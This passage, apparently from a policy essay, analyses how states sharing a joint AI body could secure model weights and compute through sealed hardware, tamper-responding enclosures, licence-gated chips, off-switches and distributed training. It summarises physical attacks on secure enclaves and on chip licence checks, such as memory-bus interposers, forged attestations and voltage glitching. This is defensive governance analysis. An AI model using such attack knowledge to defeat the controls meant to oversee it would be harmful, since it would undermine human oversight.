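Researchers have repeatedly broken sealed hardware by physical means. Two attacks, Wiretap and Battering RAM, defeated one of Intel's systems on servers with an older type of memory, according to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025). In October 2025 a third attack, TEE.fail, worked on current servers. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports that it defeated the latest protections from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA and took three minutes, although the attacker also needed control of the server's operating system. The equipment cost less than $1,000, SecurityWeek reports, and the researchers could extract keys used to sign attestations. With those keys, an attacker could run AI software unprotected while a customer believed it was sealed.

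In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presented another low-cost device, which takes minutes to install. It interfered with sealed programs on Intel and AMD processors, and could forge attestations on Intel's. The attacker needs control of the server as well as the device (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026).

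Intel responded to TEE.fail by repeating that its guarantees do not cover such physical attacks. AMD took the same view in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and said it did not plan a fix. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that a proper fix would require changes to the processors, and that waiting for one was unrealistic in 2026. It adds that guarded sites, such as cloud companies' data centres, resist these attacks better because an attacker has to reach the machine.

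This is a reasonable defence for a cloud company's customers, because a company that attacked its own servers would risk its business. *AMD SEV-SNP* describes a design that protects against the company running the server's software but assumes that the same company will not attack the hardware. In a joint body, however, the guards work for the organisation that the founders want to restrain, and its engineers already have the physical access and control of the software that these attacks need. Schneier on Security argues that physical access is exactly what such hardware ought to withstand.

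Sealed hardware also gives attackers more targets. To get the weights from a divided key, they have to compromise six government offices. But once the founders unlock the model for general use, every server running it contains the complete weights, and an attacker needs to open only one of perhaps thousands. The register of approved chips would block a forged attestation from a server bought elsewhere, but it would not stop the body from attacking a server on the register.

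The founders could put their own guards and cameras in the server rooms. That would probably deter a curious engineer, but a host government that had decided to seize the site could expel the guards.

### Enclosures that react to intruders

A stronger enclosure around the chips might make a seizure less useful. Petrie and Aarne distinguish between tamper-evident enclosures, which show that somebody has opened them, and tamper-responding ones, which permanently disable the chip before an intruder can extract its secrets.

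Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for AI treaties, by analogy with the seals and inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Tamper evidence suits a treaty that limits how states use their chips, since a state cheating secretly has to fear the next inspection. It protects weights much less well, because someone may have copied them by the time an inspector finds a broken seal. It also would not deter a government that had already broken openly with the other founders. For that case, Petrie and Aarne recommend an enclosure that responds to tampering.

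Such an enclosure would have to release the heat of a powerful chip while keeping probes out. False alarms would also have to be very rare, because each could destroy an expensive chip. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists anti-tamper hardware among the unsolved problems. *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, November 2026) reports that AMD was building protection into the back of its silicon, but apparently for its reprogrammable Versal chips and not for its AI chips.

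Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to build their proposed security hardware into all the leading AI chips. Older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become useless for frontier work. A joint body could avoid this second wait in its own data centres by buying only the new chips. Or it might add enclosures to chips it already had. Enclosures would be quicker to produce than built-in hardware but easier to separate from the chip.

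### Parts from rival makers

Even with a better enclosure, states would have to trust whoever made it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) offers one solution, in which rival blocs make duplicate parts. Everything would pass through two security processors, one designed and manufactured by each bloc, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Forging an attestation would then require help from both manufacturers. Countries outside the two blocs could trust the device as long as they didn't expect the blocs to conspire.

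The part that compares the two outputs still needs protection. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one enclosure inside another, with a different bloc making each. An intruder who knew a secret way through the outer enclosure would still have to get through the inner one. They expect the duplication to be affordable if, for example, it raises the cost of security from 5 to 10 per cent of the cost of the device.

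Alternatively, each bloc could make the enclosures for the other's chips. Each would then want to make enclosures the other couldn't open. Aarne and Petrie think this wouldn't work for the security processor, because a bloc could hide a flaw in it and later use the flaw to restrict its rival's chips.

The founding states in Forethought's proposal are allies, but they could use duplicate security processors to avoid depending entirely on American manufacturers. They would not have to build a rival to NVIDIA's AI chips. Petrie and Aarne describe a design in which the security processor controls the data going in and out of the AI chip, so nobody has to trust the chip's internal workings. Security processors are much simpler than AI chips, and companies such as Infineon in Germany and NXP in the Netherlands already make security chips. The disadvantage is that both processors must agree, so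 each maker has a veto, and the device stops if either processor fails, by accident or by design.

Somebody would also have to check that factories built the parts as designed. Aarne and Petrie propose inspectors from each bloc in the factories, independent tests of every security processor, and a much closer examination of about one finished device in a thousand. If a saboteur slipped in a thousand altered devices, the sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one. That is a useful deterrent against secretly training a model, which takes a great many chips. But as Aarne and Petrie note, stealing a model may take only one compromised device, and the sample would have only a one in a thousand chance of including it.

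## Chips that stop without a fresh licence from states

Anyone who extracts the weights from one compromised device still needs chips to run them, so the founders could lock the chips as well. Each chip would stop working unless the founders kept renewing its licence, wherever it was and whatever software it ran.

### From a random number to zero

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes how a chip could enforce the licence requirement. Suppose one licence allows 1,000 operations, though a real one would allow vastly more.

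1. When the power comes on, the chip's allowance is zero, so it can't do any useful work. It generates a random number, say 4,817, and its owner sends this to the founders.
2. If the founders agree, they sign a message that contains 4,817 and grants 1,000 operations. This is the licence.
3. The chip checks the signature against the founders' public key and checks that the message contains the number it has just issued.
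4. The chip adds 1,000 to its allowance and starts work. Each operation subtracts one.
5. Before the allowance runs out, the chip issues a new number, say 2,096. If no licence for 2,096 arrives, the allowance reaches zero and the chip halts.

The random number stops the owner from using a licence twice, because a chip waiting for 2,096 rejects a licence for 4,817. In practice, the numbers would be 128 bits long. A million chips, each with 10,000 circuits that check licences, would use about 36 trillion numbers in five years if every circuit received two licences a day. The chance that a new number matched any of those would be about 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>. Taking a chip apart wouldn't help a forger, because the chip contains only the public key.

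An ordinary remote off-switch sends a command to stop, which the body's operators could block by unplugging the cable that carries it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) points out that a chip's owner ultimately controls what information reaches it, and concludes that withholding a licence is the only reliable way to switch chips off from a distance. A dead man's handle works on the same principle, stopping a train when the driver lets go. If the operators cut the cable to a licensed chip, it can't receive a new licence and will stop when the current one runs out. The founders don't need to know where the chip is to stop it.

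Accidents can stop the chips too, because a broken connection has the same effect as a refusal. Petrie suggests making licences last for days, to leave time to send the numbers by satellite or carry them on a storage device. The founders would also need backups of their signing key, as with the key to the weights, because the chips would never work again if every copy were lost.

### Firmware, scattered circuits or a separate processor

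*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) proposes the quickest design, which would add the licence check to existing chips through a firmware update. Each licence would allow one specific chip a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace its calculations. Petrie's example allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, about a week for a chip that runs at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

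In the main version of this design, each licence carries a serial number instead of a random one, and the chip accepts only a number higher than any it has used before. This lets the founders issue several licences in advance, but it also lets the body hoard them. The chip has to record the used numbers in memory that nobody can rewrite, and Petrie thinks existing chips might have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of such memory. With 100 spare bits and one bit per licence, each licence would have to last 18 days for the chip to work for five years.

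NVIDIA's public documents suggest that its H100 chip already has the necessary security features, including a check that rejects unsigned or outdated firmware. Petrie thought that a trial version might take three months to develop and a sturdier one six. But Petrie and Aarne describe a common attack on such checks, in which an attacker disturbs the chip's voltage just as it checks the signature, so that false firmware passes. The manufacturer wouldn't need to attack the chip, because it signs the firmware, which would include the founders' public key.

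Petrie's 2025 design puts thousands of small circuits, called "security blocks", in each chip. Each block generates its own random numbers, checks its own licences and does a simple job that the chip can't do without, such as steering data left or right. If a block has no allowance, it stops doing that job and the chip's results come out wrong. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, mostly for checking signatures, so 10,000 blocks would use roughly 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors in an H100.

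Attackers usually need only one weak spot, but here they would have to get past thousands of blocks without damaging the circuits next to them. If an engineer with a very fine ion beam had a 99.9 per cent chance of altering any one block safely, the chance of safely altering all 10,000 would be about 1 in 22,000. The engineer would also have to start again with every chip.

This protection works only against attacks on one block at a time. A flaw in the shared design, or a stolen signing key, would open all the blocks at once. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several kinds of block. One kind uses no cryptography. The founders and the block share 10,000 secret random bits, and each monthly licence has to include 50 of them, which the block picks at random. After five years, used licences might have revealed half of the bits. A forger would then need about 2<sup>25</sup> guesses, which would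 take a year at one guess per second.

With 10,000 blocks on each of 100,000 chips, the founders would have to sign a billion random numbers at every renewal. In practice, they would have to automate this, as with sealed hardware. The numbers would also have to leave the data centre. Petrie acknowledges that this may worry operators of sites with no connection to outside networks, because somebody could hide secrets in the outgoing data.

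The third design is FlexHEG, short for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee". It uses the tamper-responding enclosure and separate security processor that Petrie and Aarne, who call the latter a guarantee processor, also recommend for protecting weights. This processor can examine the work going in and out of the AI chip, so the founders could refuse a licence for a large training run while letting the body keep running an approved model. A security block only counts operations, so refusing its licence stops all work on the chip.

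Recognising forbidden work is difficult, though. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a large model made of several smaller networks, each handling some of the questions. A guarantee processor monitoring one network might not detect that it was part of a larger model.

Manufacturers could put a guarantee processor on new chips. For existing chips, Petrie and Aarne consider plugging one into a spare slot, replacing the network card, or reprogramming the small control processors already in NVIDIA's chips, which reportedly number 10 to 40 per chip.

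| | Firmware licence | Security blocks | Guarantee processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a licence limits | Clock cycles | Operations | Particular kinds of work, or all work |
| Intended opponent | Smugglers, thieves and buyers evading US export controls | A secret private project with about $1 billion; if possible, a state | States, including one that breaks the rules openly |
| Main weakness | Voltage attacks and the manufacturer's signature | Flaws that all the blocks share | One processor to defeat |
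| Possible on existing chips? | Yes | No | Yes, with weaker protection |

Ansari recommends guarantee processors for international agreements because a single processor is easier to enclose, but notes that nobody has published how much one would slow the chip down. A cheaper option would be to use the H100's existing counters, which measure the chip's work. Software can access these counters, so Ansari would trust them only if the operator cooperates.

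A host government that has seized a data centre is much harder to defend against than a smuggler. Petrie designed the security blocks mainly to prevent people from secretly unlocking 10,000 or more chips, and treats a state that openly attacks its own chips as a more ambitious case. Running a stolen copy of Kimi K3 requires unlocking only 64 chips.

None of these designs has produced a chip that locks. Ansari cites a finding that no working prototype of such mechanisms exists. Petrie and Aarne mention a FlexHEG prototype, but it measures a chip's power use to help identify what the chip is doing. Intel has sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock, so licensed hardware has a commercial precedent, but those customers have much less reason than a government to break the lock.

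### Who would have to sign

Aarne and Petrie propose a basic scheme for setting the rules on FlexHEG chips. Each guarantee processor would leave the factory with the public keys of a few "approvers", probably major states or groups of states. All the approvers would have to sign any change to the rules. Each version of the rules would expire after a set time, such as three months, and the chips would lock unless the approvers replaced that version or a majority of them extended it. Early versions might last only a month so that everyone installed corrections quickly.

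Without this power to extend, one approver could refuse to sign any new version until the others gave it what it wanted. Aarne and Petrie worry particularly about a state that has found a way around the locks on its own chips. That state could shut down everyone else's chips by refusing to sign, while its own kept running.

Letting a single state extend the rules would be risky, however. If a dangerous discovery persuaded every approver to sign stricter rules, one of them could secretly extend the old rules for some of its own data centres, where the chips would have no record of the new ones. If an extension requires a majority, a cheating state needs accomplices. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each state's signing key in a device that numbers its signatures and won't sign two conflicting versions.

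With Forethought's nine founders, changing the rules would take nine signatures and extending them would take five. The Five Eyes countries could therefore keep the chips running under the old rules forever, although they would need a sixth founder to decrypt the weights. If an extension also took six signatures, any four founders could block both the extension and the decryption.

Aarne and Petrie also consider giving every approver a veto over AI development, on the grounds that AI development affects everyone. To make a veto less damaging, the chips could fall back to a short list of permitted uses instead of shutting down. They might still run in small clusters or run models the approvers had already declared safe. A founder could then stop a training run without cutting off computing power to its own hospitals. But the approvers could not reliably correct a mistake in the fallback rules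 later, and a model they had declared safe might turn out to be dangerous.

Licences for individual chips could follow a different voting rule. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a signature from any one of several major states might be enough. A chip would then stop only if all of those states refused to sign, so no single government could disable another country's chips over a quarrel.

Under the same rule, a joint body would need only one friendly member. If each of the nine founders had an independent 90 per cent chance of refusing when it should, the chance that all nine refused would be 39 per cent. If the US had seized the data centres on its territory, the chance would be zero, because the US could sign the licences itself. The rule would therefore do nothing to stop the US, which Forethought's plan is mainly meant to restrain. Petrie's firmware proposal mentions requiring signatures from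 two-thirds of the regulators, which would be six of the nine founders.

### How long the chips would keep running

A refusal doesn't stop a chip immediately, because the chip can still use up the allowance it has:

longest running time after a refusal = time left on the current licence + (number of unused licences × time each one lasts)

If licences last a week and the founders refuse to issue more just after a renewal, the chips can run for another seven days. If the body has hoarded four more licences for each chip, which the firmware design makes possible, they can run for 35 days. With licences that last three months, the body might be able to finish an entire training run that the founders had tried to stop.

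The body could keep a small workload running for much longer. Petrie's security blocks count operations, not days, so a chip that sits idle with the power on keeps its allowance. The body could run one copy of a model on 64 chips until they stopped, then move it to the next 64. 100,000 chips would make about 1,560 such groups.

| Each licence lasts | Unused licences per chip | All 100,000 chips at once | One copy, on 64 chips at a time |
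|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | None | 1 day | 4 years |
| 7 days | None | 7 days | 30 years |
| 7 days | 4 | 35 days | 150 years |
| 90 days | None | 90 days | 385 years |

The chips would wear out long before most of these periods ended, but a weekly licence would not stop a single copy within a week. So the allowance has to run down even when the chip is idle. A guarantee processor could do this with its own clock. Security blocks could count clock cycles instead of operations, although the operators might then try to slow the idle chips' clocks. Petrie's blocks already lose their whole allowance when the power goes off, so the operators couldn't save it by switching the chips off.

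The founders would also have to prevent the hoarding of licences. Petrie suggests that regulators could require a chip to give signed proof that it has used its old licences before they issue more. Random numbers prevent a licence from being saved for a later number, but a chip could still accumulate allowances from several licences in advance unless its design limited the total.

Even with a perfect clock, states must trade reliability against control. If the chips can keep running through a three-day communications failure, the body can run them for three days without permission. It could use that time to move the weights to chips that don't need a licence.

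### Locks on nuclear weapons

Governments have shared control of dangerous machines before. From 1959 to 1963, Britain's Royal Air Force operated 60 American Thor nuclear missiles. A British officer needed one key to launch a missile, and an American officer needed another to arm its warhead. Italy and Turkey had American Jupiter missiles under similar "dual-key" arrangements. Under each arrangement, either government could prevent a launch by refusing, at least as long as its officer kept control of the key.

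Members of a US congressional committee toured NATO bases in 1960 and saw allied aircraft carrying American nuclear bombs, sometimes with a single American sentry to prevent an unauthorised take-off. They doubted that this was enough. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered permissive action links, which are coded locks built into the weapons, for the American nuclear weapons in NATO countries. An allied crew or a thief could then possess a bomb but not arm it without a code that the US kept. Later versions of the locks shut down after a few wrong attempts.

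Licences would likewise move control from guards to a mechanism inside the chip. The nuclear locks have a good record, since nobody is known to have set off a nuclear weapon without authority. But the US added other safeguards to shared keys. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, it ordered the American custodians of the Jupiter missiles to destroy or disable the missiles if anyone tried to fire them without the president's permission.

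A lock also mainly delays, rather than prevents, use by a state that holds the weapon. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine was left with nearly 2,000 strategic warheads, but Moscow controlled the launch codes. Ukraine had factories that had built some of the missiles, and many experts thought its engineers could eventually have replaced the controls. Ukraine agreed to give the weapons up, so this was never tested. A host government that seized licensed chips would be in a similar position, but with better engineers and thousands of chips to practise on.

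The people in charge of a lock may also weaken it themselves. Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer, said that the Air Force kept the unlocking codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977 because it worried more about delay than about unauthorised launches. The Air Force has denied this. A joint body's engineers would have a similar motive to weaken the chips' licence check if a late licence could halt an expensive training run.

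Nuclear locks have two big advantages over chip licences. A warhead normally stays in storage, so keeping it locked costs almost nothing, whereas an idle data centre loses money every hour. The US also put its locks on weapons held by weaker allies that depended on it for protection. In Forethought's plan, the smaller countries would instead hold the codes to chips in the US.

Licences have one advantage over missile codes, which can't call back a missile after launch. A licence expires, so founders who made a mistake could correct it at the next renewal.

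### Old chips and permanent keys

Petrie would fix the founders' public key in the circuits of each security block, so that nobody, including the founders, could replace it. Anyone who stole the matching private key could then issue licences for as long as those chips lasted. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage.

If each block contained nine separate public keys, a country that left the body would keep its say over the old chips. The founders could avoid this by giving the chips one joint public key and dividing the private key among themselves, as with the stored weights. They could then refresh the shares when a member left, or change how many signatures they required, without altering the chips. A guarantee processor could accept new public keys through an update, which is more flexible, but attackers could try to forge an update.

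Licensing can't stop chips that were made without it. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip needed a licence from tomorrow, existing chips would provide half of the total computing power after ten months and a sixteenth after 40. But any chip that can run a frontier model today could still run that model without a licence.

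A joint body could agree to buy only licensed chips for its own data centres. For the rest of the world, Aarne and Petrie suggest a register of powerful chips that lack the mechanism, to stop people from stockpiling them. They accept that small numbers would probably escape the register.

The whole approach may be feasible only for a limited time. It depends on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, which lets governments impose a design on them. Ansari warns that developing and spreading the technology could take about as long as this concentration lasts. Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030.

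### Washington and NVIDIA in late 2026

As of late 2026, the US Congress is still debating the Chip Security Act, which would require a way of tracking advanced AI chips to stop smugglers from taking them to China. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, companies might comply through inspections, signed declarations or signals from the chips themselves. A government could use tracking to learn that a chip had moved, but not to shut it down.

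The act is one of three chip measures that Congress may add to its annual defence bill. Lawmakers and campaigners told Reuters that the measures' chances improved after reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had a relationship with a suspected Chinese agent (*Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*, 2026). The measures were still pending on 3 December. The head of one AI safety campaign group put the chance of at least a couple passing as high as 65 per cent (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026).

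Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the act, plans to go much further, Newsroom America reports. In the new year he intends to introduce a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced AI chip, with a check before the chip could connect. Petrie made a similar proposal in 2024.

The chip industry has resisted even tracking. In March 2026 its American trade association called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". NVIDIA belongs to the association, but Foster says the company's representatives privately told him they could meet the requirements. NVIDIA later announced, on 30 November, that cloud companies outside the US must use its Fleet Intelligence software to prove where their chips are, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*.

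Three days later, Huang told a Senate committee that smugglers were taking computers with NVIDIA chips into China, as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he added that the government sets policy and that NVIDIA's responsibility is to comply fully.

NVIDIA has been more hostile to off-switches than to tracking. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a post called "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." that a built-in off-switch would help hackers. The company also had a commercial reason to object, since China's internet regulator had summoned it a few days earlier to explain suspected security risks in a chip made for the Chinese market. Ansari considers this kind of distrust the main obstacle to remote off-switches, because many states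 will not accept another government's power to disable their chips.

A law like the one Foster wants could still help a joint body, since it would make manufacturers build chips that check licences. But an American law would presumably give the signing key to the American government. Every data centre that used these chips would then need that government's permission, including those with the half of the body's computing power that Forethought wants outside the US. The other founders could ask for chips that required their signatures too, but unless the US gave up its separate licence, it could veto the use of any of the chips. It would have no such veto over the weights if any six of the nine founders could unlock them.

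## Spreading data centres and off-switches across territories

A founding state can stop a data centre on its own soil by ordering the electricity company to disconnect it, cutting the cables, or sending police to switch the machines off. It needs no licence or special chip to do so. Forethought's plan would spread the joint body's data centres across the founding states, giving each host this power over part of the computing capacity.

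### Power, cables and police

Engineers build data centres to survive power cuts, so cutting grid power may not stop one immediately. Batteries typically power the machines for a few minutes until diesel generators take over, and the generators run until the fuel is gone. Some AI sites can run without the public grid. The first stages of xAI's Colossus and Meta's Orion used hundreds of megawatts of off-grid power, according to *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, an article by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing. To stop such a site, the host state would have to close a gas pipeline or send people in.

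Cutting the network cables stops service to outside users, but the machines keep running, and the staff can still use the model on the premises. Sending police is slower than either method but more certain, if the guards let them in.

The law may also prevent a shutdown, because international organisations usually have legal protection against these measures. The 1947 agreement on the UN's headquarters in New York bars American officials from entering the site on official business without the Secretary-General's consent. It also commits the American authorities to help keep the electricity on if the Secretary-General asks. A joint AI body would need a host agreement that omitted such protections, or at least made an exception for an emergency shutdown. But that exception would also give a host government a pretext for seizing the site.

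### Half of the compute in one country

Forethought would put half of the compute in the US and does not say how the eight other founders would divide the rest. If they shared it equally, each would host 6.25 per cent of the total.

| What happens | Compute that stops | Compute still running |
|---|---|---|
| One smaller founder stops its own sites | 6.25% | 93.75% |
| Four smaller founders stop theirs | 25% | 75% |
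| All eight smaller founders stop theirs | 50% | 50%, all in the US |
| The US stops its own sites | 50% | 50%, in eight countries |
| One founder uses a switch that reaches every site | 100% | None |
| The US seizes its sites and disconnects any remote switch, and the other eight stop theirs | 50% | 50%, under US control |
| The US seizes its sites and the other eight carry on | None | 50% under US control, 50% under the others |

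A smaller founder could do very little to slow training by closing its data centres alone. If the work spread evenly over the remaining sites, a 100-day run would take about 107 days. Four of them could keep the stored weights locked by withholding their shares of the key, but closing their data centres would stretch the run only to 133 days. All eight together would double it to 200. New Zealand's data centres would count for an eighth as much as the American ones, although the two countries' shares of the key count equally.

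Running a finished model takes so few chips that these percentages hardly matter. If the body had 100,000 chips, the American half could run about 780 copies of Kimi K3 at 64 chips per copy, and each of the smaller founders could run 97.

Whether the smaller founders could do more depends on how the off-switches work. Forethought wants "kill switches which leadership from all founding members have access to". This could mean that each leader can stop the sites in their own country, that each can stop every site, or that the leaders must act together to use the switches. Forethought intends the switches as a defence against the US, so they would have to reach every site. If each switch stopped only local sites, only the US could shut down the American half.

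Such a switch would still depend on equipment inside an American building. A government planning a seizure would disconnect that equipment first, so another founder would have to use the switch before soldiers arrived. The founders could instead install a device that, like licensed chips, needs continued approval to keep running, and cuts the power if it stops receiving a signed message from abroad. Without special chips, though, an electrician could bypass the device.

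The draft treaty leaves out the switches and allows the other half of the compute to be in the territory of "a Founding Member country or countries", so all of it could end up in Canada, for example. The US would then have to pressure only one government to get that half. If eight countries hosted it, the US would have to win over or defeat all eight, though it could still do without them if half the compute was enough.

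After a seizure, the other founders would have few physical ways left to respond. Forethought lists cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres among the threats some countries might make if the US built AGI alone, but a founder such as the Netherlands seems very unlikely to bomb data centres in Virginia.

### The Acheson–Lilienthal plan

American officials considered a similar problem with atomic energy in 1946. A committee under Dean Acheson, then the under secretary of state, and advisers led by David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium, run the plants that could make material for bombs, and spread those plants among nations. If one government seized the plants on its territory, the others would have similar plants on theirs, and the seizure would warn them of the danger.

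The plan thus relied on balance, and nobody needed to be able to switch off anyone else's plant. It was never tried. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented the UN with an amended version that included punishments no state could veto, but the Soviet Union opposed it.

Forethought's even split would create a balance of this kind, at least if the eight smaller founders kept working together after a seizure. They would need a copy of the weights to do so. A government that seized one of nine data centres would get a ninth of the computing capacity, just as seizing one of nine atomic plants would give it a ninth of their capacity. But it would also get all of the weights if the data centre could run the model by itself.

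### Training across distant sites

Most methods of training one model in several places put a complete copy in each. In data parallelism, each site trains its copy on different text, and the sites then combine their adjustments so that the copies stay the same. In the standard version, they do this after every batch of text. Google trained Gemini 2.5 this way across several nearby buildings. In May 2025, NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion weights across two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart. The two sites used 3,072 chips between them and reached more than 96 per cent of the speed of a single data centre.

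Epoch AI worked out what a much larger run would need, with a model of 72 trillion weights trained for 100 days at 23 sites in the eastern US. The sites would use ten gigawatts of power between them and share a fibre network 4,800 kilometres long. Each batch would take about five seconds to process, and the sites would have a quarter of a second to exchange their adjustments, so the run would take at most five days longer than at a single site. Neighbouring sites would need a connection of six petabits (six million gigabits) per second, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimated that building this network over land would cost $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres.

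The founders' sites would be on four continents if they included Australia and New Zealand. A loop of cable joining all nine countries might be 50,000 kilometres long. Light in a fibre takes five millionths of a second to travel a kilometre, so a signal would need a quarter of a second to go round. That delay would use up Epoch AI's whole allowance before any data had moved. The founders would also have to lay dozens of new ocean cables.

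The sites would do better to exchange adjustments less often. Researchers at Google DeepMind developed DiLoCo, a method in which each site trains its copy alone for many steps before the sites merge their results. They went up to 500 steps between merges with only a small loss of quality. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), going from one site to eight reduces performance as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. By that estimate, a joint body that spent $500 million on a run across eight countries would get a model it could have trained in one place for about $330 million.

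A newer version seems to have reduced this loss. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 9 billion weights on chips divided into eight separate groups, and the results matched those of ordinary training. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) gives average test scores of 64.1 per cent with the new method and 64.4 per cent with the ordinary one. In a simulation with eight data centres, the bandwidth needed fell from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84. The team also trained a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than conventional methods would have managed over the same distances.

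Contributors who earned rewards for supplying computing power have trained a larger model over the ordinary internet. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion weights, trained by up to 20 participants at a time. Each had at least eight B200 chips and a complete copy of the model. They trained for 20 minutes, spent 70 seconds exchanging heavily compressed adjustments, and started again, so their chips were busy about 94.5 per cent of the time. The finished model was about as good as Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023.

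Developers can also train a model without giving anyone a complete copy. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) divided a model with 8.6 billion weights into seven stages of neighbouring layers. Over 40 days, 330 computers took part, most of them with consumer graphics chips, and each held only one stage. Many computers held copies of the same stage, so the run survived 607 departures. For the same amount of computing power, the run processed 63 per cent as much text as a data centre with H100 chips.

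| | Weights | Sites | Connections | Efficiency | Complete copy at each site? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 340 billion | 2, about 1,000 km apart | Not given | More than 96% of single-site speed | Yes |
| Lidin and colleagues | 72 billion | Up to 20 at a time | 500 megabits per second in, 110 out | Chips busy 94.5% of the time | Yes |
| Douillard | 12 billion | 4 US regions | 2–5 gigabits per second | More than 20 times as fast as conventional methods | Yes |
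| Avraham and colleagues | 8.6 billion | 330 computers in 7 stages | Hundreds of megabits per second | 63% as much text per unit of computing power | No |

The efficiency figures measure different things, so they don't show which method is best, but they do show that engineers can divide a large training run between two distant sites with fast connections, or a medium-sized one among many sites with slow connections. None of these runs was at the frontier. In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest models trained over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than the leading models. Companies have trained frontier models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.5, in more than one data centre, but Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) note in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that the distances are not public. By October 2026, customers could buy computing power that spanned sites a modest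 distance apart. Lagonsin (2026), in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*, reports on a company that sells access to a single cluster made from two data centres 83 kilometres apart.

If the joint body uses the slower connections, a larger model will take longer to exchange between sites. If the founders trained a model as large as Kimi K3 and sent each weight as a two-byte number, one complete exchange would move 5.6 terabytes out of every site. At 100 gigabits per second, that would take seven and a half minutes. This delay is tolerable if the sites exchange results every few hours, and compression would shorten it.

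Kryś and colleagues distinguish "distributed" training, in which one organisation coordinates several sites, from "decentralised" training, in which nobody is in charge. They worry that a fully decentralised network would have no obvious off-switch. A joint body's training would be distributed, and the founders would know where every site was. But it could use the same methods, which make cutting a cable less effective as an off-switch. If a host cut a site's dedicated fibre, the site might be able to keep training over an ordinary commercial connection.

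### Resilience against control

Douillard, Rush and colleagues designed their system to keep training when sites drop out. A central program, the syncer, collects results from the sites that are still working and can proceed with only one. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips, each of which failed about once a year, a run divided into eight groups spent 88 per cent of its time on useful work. A conventional run that could also drop failed chips and continue with fewer spent 58 per cent. This resilience is very useful to a company, but it is a problem for a founding state that closes its data centre to stop a dangerous training run, because the system would treat the closure as a hardware failure and keep training.

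The founders could raise the minimum, so that the syncer waited until six of nine sites had reported. This would slow training somewhat. When Douillard, Rush and colleagues mixed faster and slower chips and made the syncer wait for all eight groups, the share of time spent on useful work fell from 100 to 84 per cent. The bigger problem is that the body would run the program that sets the minimum, so anyone who controlled the program could change it. Each site would also have a complete copy of the model, which it could go on training alone.

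Withdrawing a site has a lasting effect only if it holds something the other sites lack, such as some of the model's layers. The table compares three ways to place the model at nine sites, assuming that an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of seizing the weights at any one site and, separately, that each site has a 10 per cent chance of being out of action.

| What each site holds | Chance that the attacker gets the whole model | Chance that nobody can run it |
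|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 61% | 1 in a billion |
| One third, with each third at three sites | 2% | 0.3% |
| One ninth | 1 in a billion | 61% |

Complete copies protect the service but expose the weights, and dividing the model into ninths does the reverse. A compromise would be to divide it into thirds and have three states hold each one, but this would change who could block whom. States could stop the model only if all three holders of the same third refused. The US could keep it running with just one willing partner from each of the other two groups, whereas it would need five partners to unlock a divided key.

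The unequal split of compute causes another difficulty, because a chain of sites runs only as fast as the site with the most work per chip. The American sites would have eight times as many chips as any other country's, so most American chips would be idle if each country held a ninth of the layers. To keep every chip busy, the US would have to hold half of the layers.

A divided model is also slow to use, since every new token has to pass through all the countries in the chain. Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, try to avoid this with a model that refines a whole passage in one trip through the chain instead of producing one token per trip. They ran speed tests on three hosts with models of up to 75.8 billion weights. The version they trained to write text was far smaller, so it is too early to tell whether such models would write well enough.

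### The International Space Station in 2022

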